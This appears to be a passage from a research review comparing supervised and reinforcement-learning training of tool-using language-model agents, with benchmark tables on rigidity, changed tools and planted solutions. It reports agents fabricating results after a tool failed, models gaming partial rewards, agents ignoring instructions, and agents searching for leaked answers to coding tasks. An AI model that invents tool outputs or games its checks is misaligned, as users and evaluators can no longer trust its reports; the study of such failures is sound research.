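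Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When trained with all-or-nothing matching, the model scored 84.82% on their selection of BFCL tasks. Adding a reward of 0.2 for correct formatting lowered the score to 83.74%, and adding another 0.2 for the right tool name lowered it to 82.58%. They suggest that the model learned to earn the easy partial rewards without getting the whole call right.

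The two experiments used different forms of partial credit and different amounts of data. *ToolRL* trained on 4,000 examples, while Zhang and colleagues drew on a pool of nearly 70,000. Partial credit can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, so GRPO still gets a signal when no attempt fully succeeds. This probably matters most for weaker models and small datasets. With a stronger model and plenty of examples, enough attempts may succeed for the strict reward to work.

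*MATCH* provides a more direct comparison, using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same 4,000 examples throughout. It also tests the models on API-Bank, a benchmark of dialogues with 73 tools and three levels of difficulty.

| Training | API-Bank, overall | API-Bank, hardest level | BFCL, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.48% | 44.27% | 41.97% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 60.47% | 36.64% | 53.91% |
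| *ToolRL* partial credit | 64.32% | 35.11% | 57.73% |
| *MATCH* partial credit | 66.67% | 41.98% | 59.62% |
| *MATCH* partial credit, examples chosen by difficulty | 72.19% | 62.60% | 62.87% |

Partial credit beat all-or-nothing matching by almost 4 points on each benchmark. Requiring the right tool before giving credit for the arguments added about 2 more. But with the original training examples, all three rewards left the model worse on API-Bank's hardest level than it had been before training. The run in the last row kept the reward from the row above but used examples near the limit of the model's current ability, along with some harder ones. That raised the score on the hardest level by more than 20 points, far more than any change in strictness did.

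### How reference-trained agents handle other tasks

BFCL and API-Bank largely test whether a model makes the expected calls, which is close to what the training rewarded. *ToolRL* also includes a more demanding test on Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions. The models could search the web however they liked and were scored only on their final answers. The table compares SFT with RL on the same 4,000 examples.

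| Model | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 20.8% | 23.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 52.0% | 49.6% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 69.6% | 30.4% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 34.4% | 48.8% | 52.0% |

Both kinds of training used a single reference call for each step, so the number of accepted calls can't explain why SFT cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by more than half while RL improved it a little. SFT trains the model to reproduce the whole recorded response, while the RL reward scores only the format and the calls, which leaves the model free to reason in its own way. A quarter of the examples also had randomized names for tools and arguments, so the model had to read the descriptions. As in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, that variation could have discouraged memorization, but SFT used the same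 examples and still produced a much lower score.

RL's advantage over SFT is sometimes smaller than this. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 5,518 examples and tested them on BFCL. SFT on the calls alone scored 81.47%, SFT on calls with written reasoning scored 82.71%, and RL scored 83.24%. BFCL's questions were much closer to the training tasks than Bamboogle's are, so a memorized habit was less likely to cause errors.

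Results on unfamiliar tools are less complete. In *ToolRL*, the RL-trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the SFT versions at tool calls in programming languages that its training hadn't covered. Zhang and colleagues report that training raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score by more than 20 points on API-Bank and more than 30 on ACEBench. Both benchmarks have their own collections of tools, but the scores don't separate tools that are new to the model from tools similar to the 26,507 in one of its training sources.

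BFCL also tests whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none of those offered is relevant, which training to match a reference call might discourage. In *ToolRL*, RL had mixed effects on this. It raised the share of correct refusals from 56.0% to 84.9% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 62.7% to 76.7% for the 7-billion one, but lowered it from 82.5% to 56.4% for the smallest Qwen model and from 66.1% to 62.2% for Llama. The smallest model had made few correct tool calls before training, so it probably scored high at first because it seldom used tools at all.

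The researchers give an example in which a user wants a ticket for an 11 p.m. movie in San Jose. The model has a ticket-buying tool but doesn't know which movie or date the user wants, so it asks for both. It recognized when to ask even though its training reward compared every call with a single reference. But this is one selected example, and some of the training data already included cases where the right response was to answer without a tool.

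### What outcome-only reward leaves out

Removing the reference path altogether creates other problems. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve math problems with a Python interpreter and rewarded them only for the final answer. During training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rose from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on the AIME competition.

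More calls aren't necessarily a fault, because the model also became much more accurate. To find out how many of the calls it needed, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a different reward. The reward was still 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but each tool call in a correct attempt now reduced the reward by 0.05. The table gives the model's accuracy, with the average number of tool-call rounds in parentheses.

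| Training | GSM8K (school math) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.71% (1.5) | 10.42% (1.4) | 2.92% (1.5) |
| Reward for the answer only | 92.34% (2.2) | 40.00% (4.5) | 23.33% (8.6) |
| Reward for the answer, minus the cost of calls | 92.44% (0.3) | 35.83% (2.3) | 24.17% (2.5) |

Average accuracy fell by about 1 point while the number of tool calls fell by two-thirds, so many of the earlier calls were unnecessary. The model cut its calls by the largest proportion on school math, which it could usually solve without the tool, and by a smaller proportion on competition problems. It seems to have become modestly better at judging when a tool is worth using, although its accuracy on the 2024 competition fell by 4 points.

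Under the answer-only reward, correct attempts with ten calls and with none get the same reward, so another call is worthwhile if it improves accuracy even slightly. With the penalty for calls included, a model that is right 80% of the time without the tool gets a higher average reward from one call only if the call raises its accuracy above about 82%. The new reward also lets GRPO learn when every attempt in a group is correct, because attempts with fewer calls score higher.

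Every sequence of calls that leads to a correct answer still gets a positive reward under both rules. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of penalizing wasted steps fairly well, but doesn't test the effect of the number of accepted paths. It also shows that accepting any path won't by itself eliminate the wasteful part of rigid behavior, because a model can learn to run code on every problem even though no grader ever required it.

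An outcome reward also does not ensure that the agent uses its own reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of task from *REASONING GYM*, rewarding correct answers. They then tested the model's written reasoning in two ways.

The first test cuts the reasoning off early and has the model answer immediately. If the answer's probability hardly changes wherever the cut falls, the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began. The second test removes the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to another model, with and without the original question. If that model reaches the same answer both times, the reasoning was complete enough to follow without the question.

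After training, the reasoning affected the answer less on 19 of the 40 tasks and was less complete on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. For instance, in a matrix task, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

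Yu and colleagues show that letting a model reach an answer in any way doesn't ensure that it works the answer out step by step. When they added rewards for the two measured properties, both improved and accuracy stayed about the same. Their tests don't establish whether the reasoning is valid, because a chain of false steps could strongly influence the answer and a second model could follow it to the same wrong result. The tasks also involve no tools or changing environments.

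### Judging steps without a script

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared rewards for final answers with feedback on each step of the solution. On school math problems, the two methods produced similar rates of correct final answers. Getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a learned model that imitated such feedback.

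Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to harder math problems. They used the judgments to train a model to score solutions, then had it choose the best of many attempts at each problem. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scoring model trained only on final answers. They didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result concerns the quality of the scoring model rather than what an agent learns from it.

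In this approach, called *process supervision*, people judged whether each step was sound in solutions that the model had written itself. Action matching also checks intermediate steps, but it compares them with a recorded solution. To multiply 24 by 15, for example, a model could add 240 and 120 or multiply 12 by 30. A person would accept both methods as sound, but a program using action matching would reject whichever one wasn't recorded. Evidence that process supervision works is therefore not evidence for action matching.

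In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) apply a similar idea to agents that search the web and run code. A language model reads the agent's sequence of tool calls and judges whether the agent did enough to answer the question. The reward is the average of several such judgments, minus penalties for repeated calls and errors. There is no reference path, so two different searches can both earn full credit.

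Compared with RL that rewards the quality of the final answer, the new method raised the share of correct answers on a set of Chinese factual questions from 45.2% to 51.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 40.0% to 45.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The judged completeness of the tool calls rose more, but that measure is close to the training reward, so the factual questions are the fairer test.

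Besides the reward, the systems differed in how they divided the work. Li and colleagues trained one model to choose the tool calls and left another to write the answer, while the comparison agent learned to do both. This separation already helped after SFT alone, when the 8-billion-parameter system with separate roles answered 44.4% of the factual questions correctly, against 41.4% for the combined agent. About half of the final 6.4-point advantage was therefore present before RL introduced the new reward.

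The judge also made many mistakes. On 925 attempts that people had labeled, judging whether the tool calls were complete matched the human labels 74.6% of the time, while judging the final answer matched them 65.3% of the time. A reward for completeness could also encourage unnecessary searches, and the penalty for repeated calls would apply to only some of them. Training on final answers barely increased tool use in these experiments, but it roughly tripled the number of calls in Zeng and colleagues' math experiments. An agent rewarded only for its answers can evidently learn to use tools too little or too much, depending on the task and the habits it starts with.

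## Tests that change the tools or rules after training

Most of the training comparisons so far tested agents on tasks where nothing had changed that would make a learned sequence wrong. Researchers can test whether an agent keeps repeating such a sequence by training it in one version of an environment and then changing the tools or rules. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in OpenAgent, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used a sandbox simple enough that they could change one thing at a time, and tested the same model before and after training.

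### A one-way loop of lookups

The sandbox contains public data on places in Beijing. The researchers replaced each place's name and phone number with random characters so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and they used different places for training and testing.

The agent has 12 tools, three of which form a one-way loop. One finds a place's coordinates from its name, a second finds the phone number from the coordinates, and a third finds the name from the phone number. To get from a name to a phone number, the agent therefore has to look up the coordinates first. The other tools return districts, categories, distances and ticket prices. Answering a question takes one to six tool calls.

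Lv and colleagues generated 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT on worked solutions and another by GRPO, with a reward of 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.2 for the correct format. Training continued until the scores on unchanged tasks leveled off. They then ran the tests in the table, which shows the share of questions each version answered correctly.

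| Test | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| New rule for adult ticket prices | 28.0% | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| Shortcut tool added (three versions) | 23.4–35.7% | 80.5–81.9% | 87.7–92.5% |
| Same structure, medical setting | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |
| Order of lookups reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

### A changed rule

The price tool returns a discounted price, and the agent often has to work out the original. During training, the discounted adult price was always half the original price. For the test, the researchers changed the documentation to say it was a tenth of the original price.

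The RL version applied the new rule with no loss of accuracy. The SFT version lost 13 points, a large drop given that only about a third of the questions involve prices. In one example, the tool returned 18.8 and the model wrote that the factor was now 0.1, but then gave the original price as 94 instead of 188. Dividing by the old factor for children's tickets, 0.2, gives 94.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar failure in a card game where the model combines four card values to reach 24. In training, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10. When the prompt gave these cards another value, most of the SFT-trained models solved almost no hands. Training with several different values for these cards greatly improved results on values the models had never seen.

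### A shortcut

In another test, a new tool did the work of two old ones, for example by returning a phone number from a name. The old tools evidently still worked, because the SFT version kept its accuracy while hardly using the new one. An agent that ignored the new tool would therefore make an extra call but still get the right answer. The table shows how often each version called the new tool.

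| New tool | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to phone number | 6.1% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Coordinates to name | 27.7% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| Phone number to coordinates | 11.7% | 1.1% | 14.5% |

SFT almost eliminated use of the shortcuts, a clearer result than the one for RL. Lv and colleagues conclude that the RL version abandoned its memorized sequence in favor of the shortcut. It did so in some cases, and its average number of calls per question fell from 2.68 to as low as 2.49. But the untrained model used two of the three shortcuts more often than the RL version. Many questions have no use for a given shortcut, so a low rate isn't necessarily a fault, and the untrained model may have called the new tools indiscriminately.

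### A reversed order

For the hardest test, the researchers reversed the loop. For instance, a tool that had found a name from a phone number now found a phone number from a name. The documentation stated the new order, so an agent that read it could answer every question. This test resembles the earlier example of a shop that needs B before A.

Each trained version kept about 48% of its original accuracy, while the untrained model kept 69%. The trained versions still answered about twice as many questions correctly as the untrained model. The researchers read the records of individual attempts and found that both trained versions often acted as if the old order still applied.

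The reversal also changed some tool names, which might have confused the agents, but this is unlikely to explain the RL version's failure. The RL version still scored 87.8% in a test that moved the questions and tools to a medical setting, with new names throughout but the same order of lookups. It had apparently learned to read what each tool did but still assumed the tools fit together in the same order. The SFT version also had trouble with new names, so both the names and the reversed order could have contributed to its failure.

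The SFT result also depends on when training stopped. The SFT version answered 15.1% of the reversed questions after 600 training steps and 39.7% after 800, while its score on unchanged tasks barely changed. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes a similar pattern in SFT on long written reasoning, where performance on unfamiliar tasks first falls and then recovers. Testing a single checkpoint could therefore make SFT look more rigid than it would be after longer training.

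### Broken tools and impossible questions

Lv and colleagues also made tools fail partway through a task. In one test, a tool returned an unavailability error, and another tool could do the same job. They scored how quickly the agent gave up on the broken tool, with 1 for an immediate switch and values closer to 0 the more times it retried. They ran the test separately on three tools.

The SFT version scored between 0.01 and 0.21, the RL version between 0.15 and 0.52, and the untrained model between 0.33 and 0.80. On two of the three tools, the RL version was slower to switch than the untrained model. But when the error message named a replacement, the RL version scored at least 0.98 and answered about 89% of all questions correctly. RL produced an agent that followed explicit directions well but was less good at finding another method on its own.

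In other tests, the task had no solution because the question left out necessary information or because an essential tool failed and nothing could replace it. When a tool failed this way, the untrained model refused to answer 12.2% of the time, while the SFT version refused 0.2% of the time. In one example, the SFT version reported a distance of 10,343.2 meters as though the broken tool had returned it.

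The RL version usually noticed the failure but often made up an answer anyway. After writing that the distance tool was unavailable, it continued, "let's assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters." It sometimes correctly said that it couldn't calculate the distance, but its refusal rate was also low.

Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward designed as if every problem had an answer. That is plausible for the RL version, since a refusal could never have earned the 0.8 for correctness. But the SFT version, which had no such reward, refused even less often. The more general cause is probably that neither version's training included impossible questions. The RL version was good at following new directions but poor at knowing when to stop, so these are separate skills.

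### Adding disturbances to SFT

The researchers then changed the SFT data so that about 30% of it contained disturbances of three kinds:

- **Unexpected feedback:** a tool returns something unusual, such as a notice that a value is out of date, and the worked solution shows how to recover.
- **Fatal errors:** a tool fails with no alternative, and the solution ends in a refusal.
- **Renaming:** the names and documentation of tools appear in different words.

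They generated the disturbances automatically, without using the specific changes in the tests. The table shows the results after 800 steps. The first three rows give the change in accuracy compared with unchanged tasks, so numbers closer to zero are better. In the first row, a tool keeps its name, but its documentation says it no longer does what it did before.

| Test | Ordinary SFT | All disturbances | Feedback only | Fatal errors only | Renaming only |
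|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, new function | −50.4 | −4.1 | −30.1 | −38.9 | −14.9 |
| Error names a replacement | −45.3 | −5.3 | −3.2 | −36.5 | −34.2 |
| Reversed order | −28.0 | −9.8 | −27.0 | −31.7 | −10.6 |
| Refusals when no tool works | 0.2% | 99.6% | 1.7% | 99.2% | 2.1% |

Training on each kind of disturbance mostly helped with the problem it resembled. Practice at recovering from odd feedback didn't teach the agent to refuse, and practice at refusing did little to help it recover. The agent trained on all three kinds usually continued when an error named a replacement, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse after any error.

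The gain on the reversed order is more surprising because it came almost entirely from renaming. When tool names and descriptions vary, an agent has to read the documentation to know what each tool does, and it may then notice what information each tool requires. The size of this gain is uncertain because the table gives a loss of 28.0 for ordinary SFT, while the study's detailed results show accuracy falling by about 43 points.

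As in the Sokoban experiment by Lin and colleagues, the improvement came from varied training data and did not require accepting more paths. This is consistent with the simplified theoretical model in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), in which SFT generalizes to new problems when the training data cover the necessary method well.

Lv and colleagues applied the remedy only to SFT, so we don't know how much it would help the RL version. To check whether the problems were specific to their sandbox, they replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both ordinary versions. The failures with renamed tools, unclear feedback and impossible tasks appeared again, but they didn't test the reversed order in this check.

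### Renamed actions in other environments

A broader study suggests that agents trained on recorded paths can depend on the exact names of their actions. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments from two existing benchmarks. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other used meaningless symbols. The prompt still listed the valid actions and what each one did, and the tasks and the effects of the actions stayed the same.

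The largest drop was in WebShop, a simulated online store. AgentLM-14b, a model fine-tuned on paths recorded from a stronger model, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which didn't have this fine-tuning, scored 46, 56.4 and 50.5. But GPT-5-mini, also without this fine-tuning, fell from 36.2 with the original names to 34.2 with synonyms and 1.3 with symbols.

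The researchers also fine-tuned newer models themselves so they could compare each one before and after training. The table shows Qwen3 14B's scores in the online store, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text).

| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Before | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| WebShop | After | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
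| SciWorld | Before | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| SciWorld | After | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| ALFWorld | Before | 50.5 | 49 | 45 |
| ALFWorld | After | 55 | 44 | 36 |

In WebShop, the model kept almost all of its gain from training when the names changed, so it must have learned much more than the names. In SciWorld, it lost nearly half the gain with synonyms and most of it with symbols. In ALFWorld, training helped a little with the original names but made the model worse than before with changed ones. The same training data can evidently teach a skill that transfers in one environment and a habit that fails under small changes in another.

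In one WebShop task, a fine-tuned agent tried to click on a product option. The environment returned a message that "click" was invalid and "press" should be used, but the agent's next action was another click. In ALFWorld, an agent kept using "go to" after the feedback gave "navigate to" as the replacement. This behavior fits the definition of rigid procedure-following better than a low score does, because the agents repeated an old action after receiving feedback that it no longer worked. Across the environments in AgentGym, one of the two benchmarks, untrained models rarely used the old names.

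Gu and colleagues also tested which name agents prefer when both the old and new names work. For each task, they took the ratio of how often an agent used the two names, then averaged these ratios, so a result of 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, the untrained GPT-3.5 had a ratio of 0.96, while a fine-tuned AgentLM model had a ratio of 15.5. In WebShop, the same fine-tuned model had a ratio of 1.00, even though its score collapsed when the old names stopped working. A ratio of 1 therefore does not rule out a serious dependence on the old names.

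The researchers observed that this dependence tended to be stronger in environments with many actions and limited training data. They suggest that an agent with many actions to learn will memorize their names instead of learning what they do. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding on symbolic patterns, where a larger vocabulary discouraged memorization. But the environments also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of actions.

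In a database environment, early SFT raised Qwen3 8B's score with the original names and lowered it with the new ones, but the scores with new names recovered as training continued. The recovery was weaker when the agent operated a computer by typed commands, and in SciWorld the scores with new names stayed lower throughout. A developer who looked only at the scores with the original names would have missed these changes.

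### Familiar puzzles with different facts

Language models can show similar rigidity on written problems without tools. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 math problems and wrote 80 variations on ten well-known puzzles so that the familiar solution would give the wrong answer. One variation changes the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual Fibonacci answer.

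Several of the models can answer either directly or after long written reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers in each mode. The math problems are altered versions of questions from the AIME competition.

| Model | Math, direct | Math, long reasoning | Puzzles, direct | Puzzles, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 43.4% | 29.6% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.7% | 20.8% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
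| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% | 46.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% | 46.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Misreading the question doesn't explain the difference on the puzzles. Another model checked whether the early part of each answer reflected the altered conditions. Qwen3 32B's puzzle answers reflected them 96% of the time with long reasoning and 84% of the time when it answered directly. But of the answers that reflected them, 38% were correct with long reasoning and 74% without. Qwen3 32B often recognized the new condition and then dismissed it, for example as a typing error.

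Jang and colleagues describe this as a limitation of reasoning models trained by RL, but they don't identify which part of the training causes it. The table compares modes of a single model with the same training history, so the gap between them shows the effect of reasoning at length. RL may or may not be responsible for how the model uses that extra reasoning.

Shortening the reasoning also failed as a general fix. With a tight limit, Qwen3 32B's score on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. The model needed long reasoning to solve hard problems, even though that reasoning also led it back to a familiar solution.

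*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 30 riddles and a version of each without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is three days later.

Nine models correctly answered 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people in the study correctly answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that wasn't there. The people tended to take questions literally, which hurt their scores on the real riddles.

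Memory seems to have contributed to the models' errors. When the researchers gave them the first 40% of a riddle, some could continue it almost word for word. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely to solve its altered version.

The models answered with extended reasoning turned off, and the prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation, so this experiment doesn't show how they would do with more time to reason. The results on the altered puzzles suggest that extra reasoning might not help, although the models tested there are older. Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally, while each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

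These riddles show that a model can repeat a familiar solution even if no agent training rewarded one particular path. It may have learned the solution by reading it many times in pretraining. The models without agent training in the Beijing and action-name experiments help to separate such habits from those that agent training adds.

### The grader or the unchanging tasks

The RL version in the Beijing sandbox learned a fixed order of calls, even though its grader checked only the answer and its format and would have accepted any order. The tools made many of these tasks single-path because the loop ran in only one direction. An agent that had a name to look up could get the phone number only through the coordinates.

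The loop also ran in the same direction in every training task. Since the grader already accepted every route that worked, the most likely cause of the fixed order is that the tasks never varied. Confirming this would require training another RL version with the same reward on tasks where the direction changed and the documentation explained it. Lv and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, came closer to it with a different set of disturbances. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using the training code and partial-credit reward from *ToolRL*, and changed only the data. They replaced the 4,000 original examples with a similar number that contained misspelled requests, reworded documentation, duplicate tools or misleading descriptions.

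The new model's accuracy on ordinary tasks was 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for the published *ToolRL* model. It recovered about 27% of the accuracy that the published model had lost on tasks with misleading information about the tools. It recovered about the same share when the first call returned an error such as a timeout, although its training had included no such errors. These results are direct evidence that varied tasks can make an agent more robust even if the grader still compares every call with a single reference.

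However, an agent passed the error test by trying again with the correct tool. The gain could therefore reflect persistence and doesn't show that the agent would find another method if the tool stayed broken. In the Beijing sandbox, repeating the failed call was the wrong response.

The effect of a reward can also depend on what the agent learned beforehand. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes applying the same RL training to command-line agents after either narrow or diverse SFT. After narrow SFT, RL raised scores on tasks like those in training but lowered them on other benchmarks. After diverse SFT, with all other settings unchanged, RL raised scores on the other benchmarks too, whether or not the reward gave partial credit. The researchers consider the decline after narrow SFT consistent with reward hacking, but the benchmark scores alone can't distinguish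 that from an agent repeating a fixed procedure.

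## Tests that plant an unexpected answer in the environment

When a tool breaks or its name changes, an error message usually alerts the agent. An agent that comes across something useful by accident gets no such signal, because its original plan still works. To study this situation, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), from the AI companies Cohere and Poolside, put the complete answer to each task where the agent was likely to find it and recorded whether the agent used it (*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*).

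### A solution in plain sight

The researchers altered three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, they added a script called `solution.sh` to the folder where the agent starts work. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday jobs, such as managing email and calendars, by sending commands to simulated apps. The researchers added a command to the help listing and described it as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

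Each agent attempted every task ten times. An attempt counted as *discovery* if the planted file or command appeared in the output of any command the agent ran. It counted as *interaction* if the agent then issued a command that named it, for example to read or run the script. Success rates alone can't distinguish the two, because an agent that ignores the answer may still solve the task another way. The table gives the share of each agent's attempts that counted as discovery, then the share that counted as interaction.

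| Agent | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The planted answers helped little on benchmarks where agents rarely used them. They raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

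Agents in AppWorld had instructions to open the help listing first, so they could hardly avoid seeing the command, but they still didn't use it. On Terminal-Bench, the gap between seeing the script and using it is smaller than the paper's title suggests. GLM-4.7 and the fine-tuned Command A used the script in about 63% of the attempts where they saw it, and gpt-oss-120b in about 46%.

The file's name made little difference. On SWE-bench, agents used a file called `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in 7.0% of attempts and one called `SOLUTION.sh` in 8.4%. Splitting the Terminal-Bench solution between two files didn't reduce its use, but encrypting it and supplying decryption instructions cut the rate from 37% to about 20%.

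### Extra tools, longer reasoning and stronger prompts

Engländer and colleagues then looked for settings that changed how often agents used the answer. On SWE-bench, they compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file-editing tool. They ran the comparison in two harnesses, Terminus and SWE-agent, using gpt-oss-120b and a version of Command A fine-tuned on coding tasks.

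| Model and harness | Used the answer: command line only | Used the answer: with editor | Solved the task: command line only | Solved the task: with editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 48.6% |
| Command A, Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 35.2% |

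The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing right away, while agents without one have to look around first. Command A's fine-tuning had never included the editor, so any such habit must have come from earlier training. Agents that did use the answer typically reached it at step 18 with the editor and step 15 without, so the editor didn't simply delay them.

But the editor also raised the success rate in every row and on the unmodified benchmark. An agent can therefore get better at ordinary tasks while paying less attention to surprises. This is an exception to the researchers' claim that the settings that favor curiosity also give the best ordinary performance.

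Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the planted answer from 11.1% to 37.1% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-bench, but use stayed near zero on AppWorld. Jang and colleagues found that when puzzles had been altered, long reasoning led models back to the familiar solutions, so extra reasoning can evidently help or hurt.

The wording of the prompt also affected how often the model used the planted answer. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench answer in 23.1% of attempts. Telling the model to explore the environment before starting raised this to 29.3%, and also telling it to investigate every file it found raised it to 37.1%. That last prompt also had the highest success rate on the unmodified benchmark, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt.

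The main Terminal-Bench results all come from that last prompt, so in more than half of the attempts in which gpt-oss-120b saw the script, it also disobeyed a direct instruction to examine it. The result is therefore partly a failure to follow instructions, and the 23.1% may be closer to what the agent does unprompted.

### Suspicion, scruples or inability

An agent might have a good reason not to use a file called `solution.sh`, such as suspecting a trap or regarding it as cheating. To check for such reasons, Engländer and colleagues took the attempts in which an agent saw the answer but didn't use it, and had GLM-4.7 classify the agent's reasoning and actions over the three turns after each sighting.

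| Agent and benchmark | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it but made no plan to use it | Preferred its own approach | Suspected a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 50.0% | 44.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-bench | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 75.7% | 19.5% | 1.8% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-bench | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
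| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

In the few remaining cases, the agent planned to look at the answer but never did. In one AppWorld example of a passing mention, the agent listed the available apps, including "solution", then read the help page for the phone app, which it needed for its original plan.

This is fairly strong evidence against suspicion. The researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct each time. They also point out that an agent deliberately avoiding the answer would be unlikely to use it more after thinking longer. However, Yu and colleagues' experiments showed that written reasoning doesn't always determine what a model does, so an agent could have a reason it never writes down.

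Reluctance to cheat is harder to rule out, because the prompts told agents to complete the task "all by yourself". But few agents gave a preference for their own approach as a reason, and other agents have readily used or looked for existing answers. *AuraForge* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents in security, reports that in 16% of 5,174 runs, and in up to 40% of one model's runs, agents retrieved an existing implementation of the feature they were supposed to write. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly all of the newer models in a test of hard coding tasks searched for leaked answers. An agent may therefore search hard for an answer when it is stuck and still pass over one that it wasn't looking for.

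The remaining possibility is that the agents couldn't use the answer. Engländer and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench by giving gpt-oss-120b progressively more help.

| Help given | Used the planted file | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no planted file | – | 44.5% |
| Planted file | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| Planted file, and a message on first sight asking whether anything observed was relevant | 53.3% | 60.0% |
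| Solution written into the agent's first reasoning step | – | 61.7% |
| Solution written into the task prompt | – | 76.3% |
| Planted file, and an instruction to run it | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The agent could usually use the solution once someone pointed it out. Inability still explains some of the failures, since almost a fifth of attempts failed even when the prompt told the agent to run the script.

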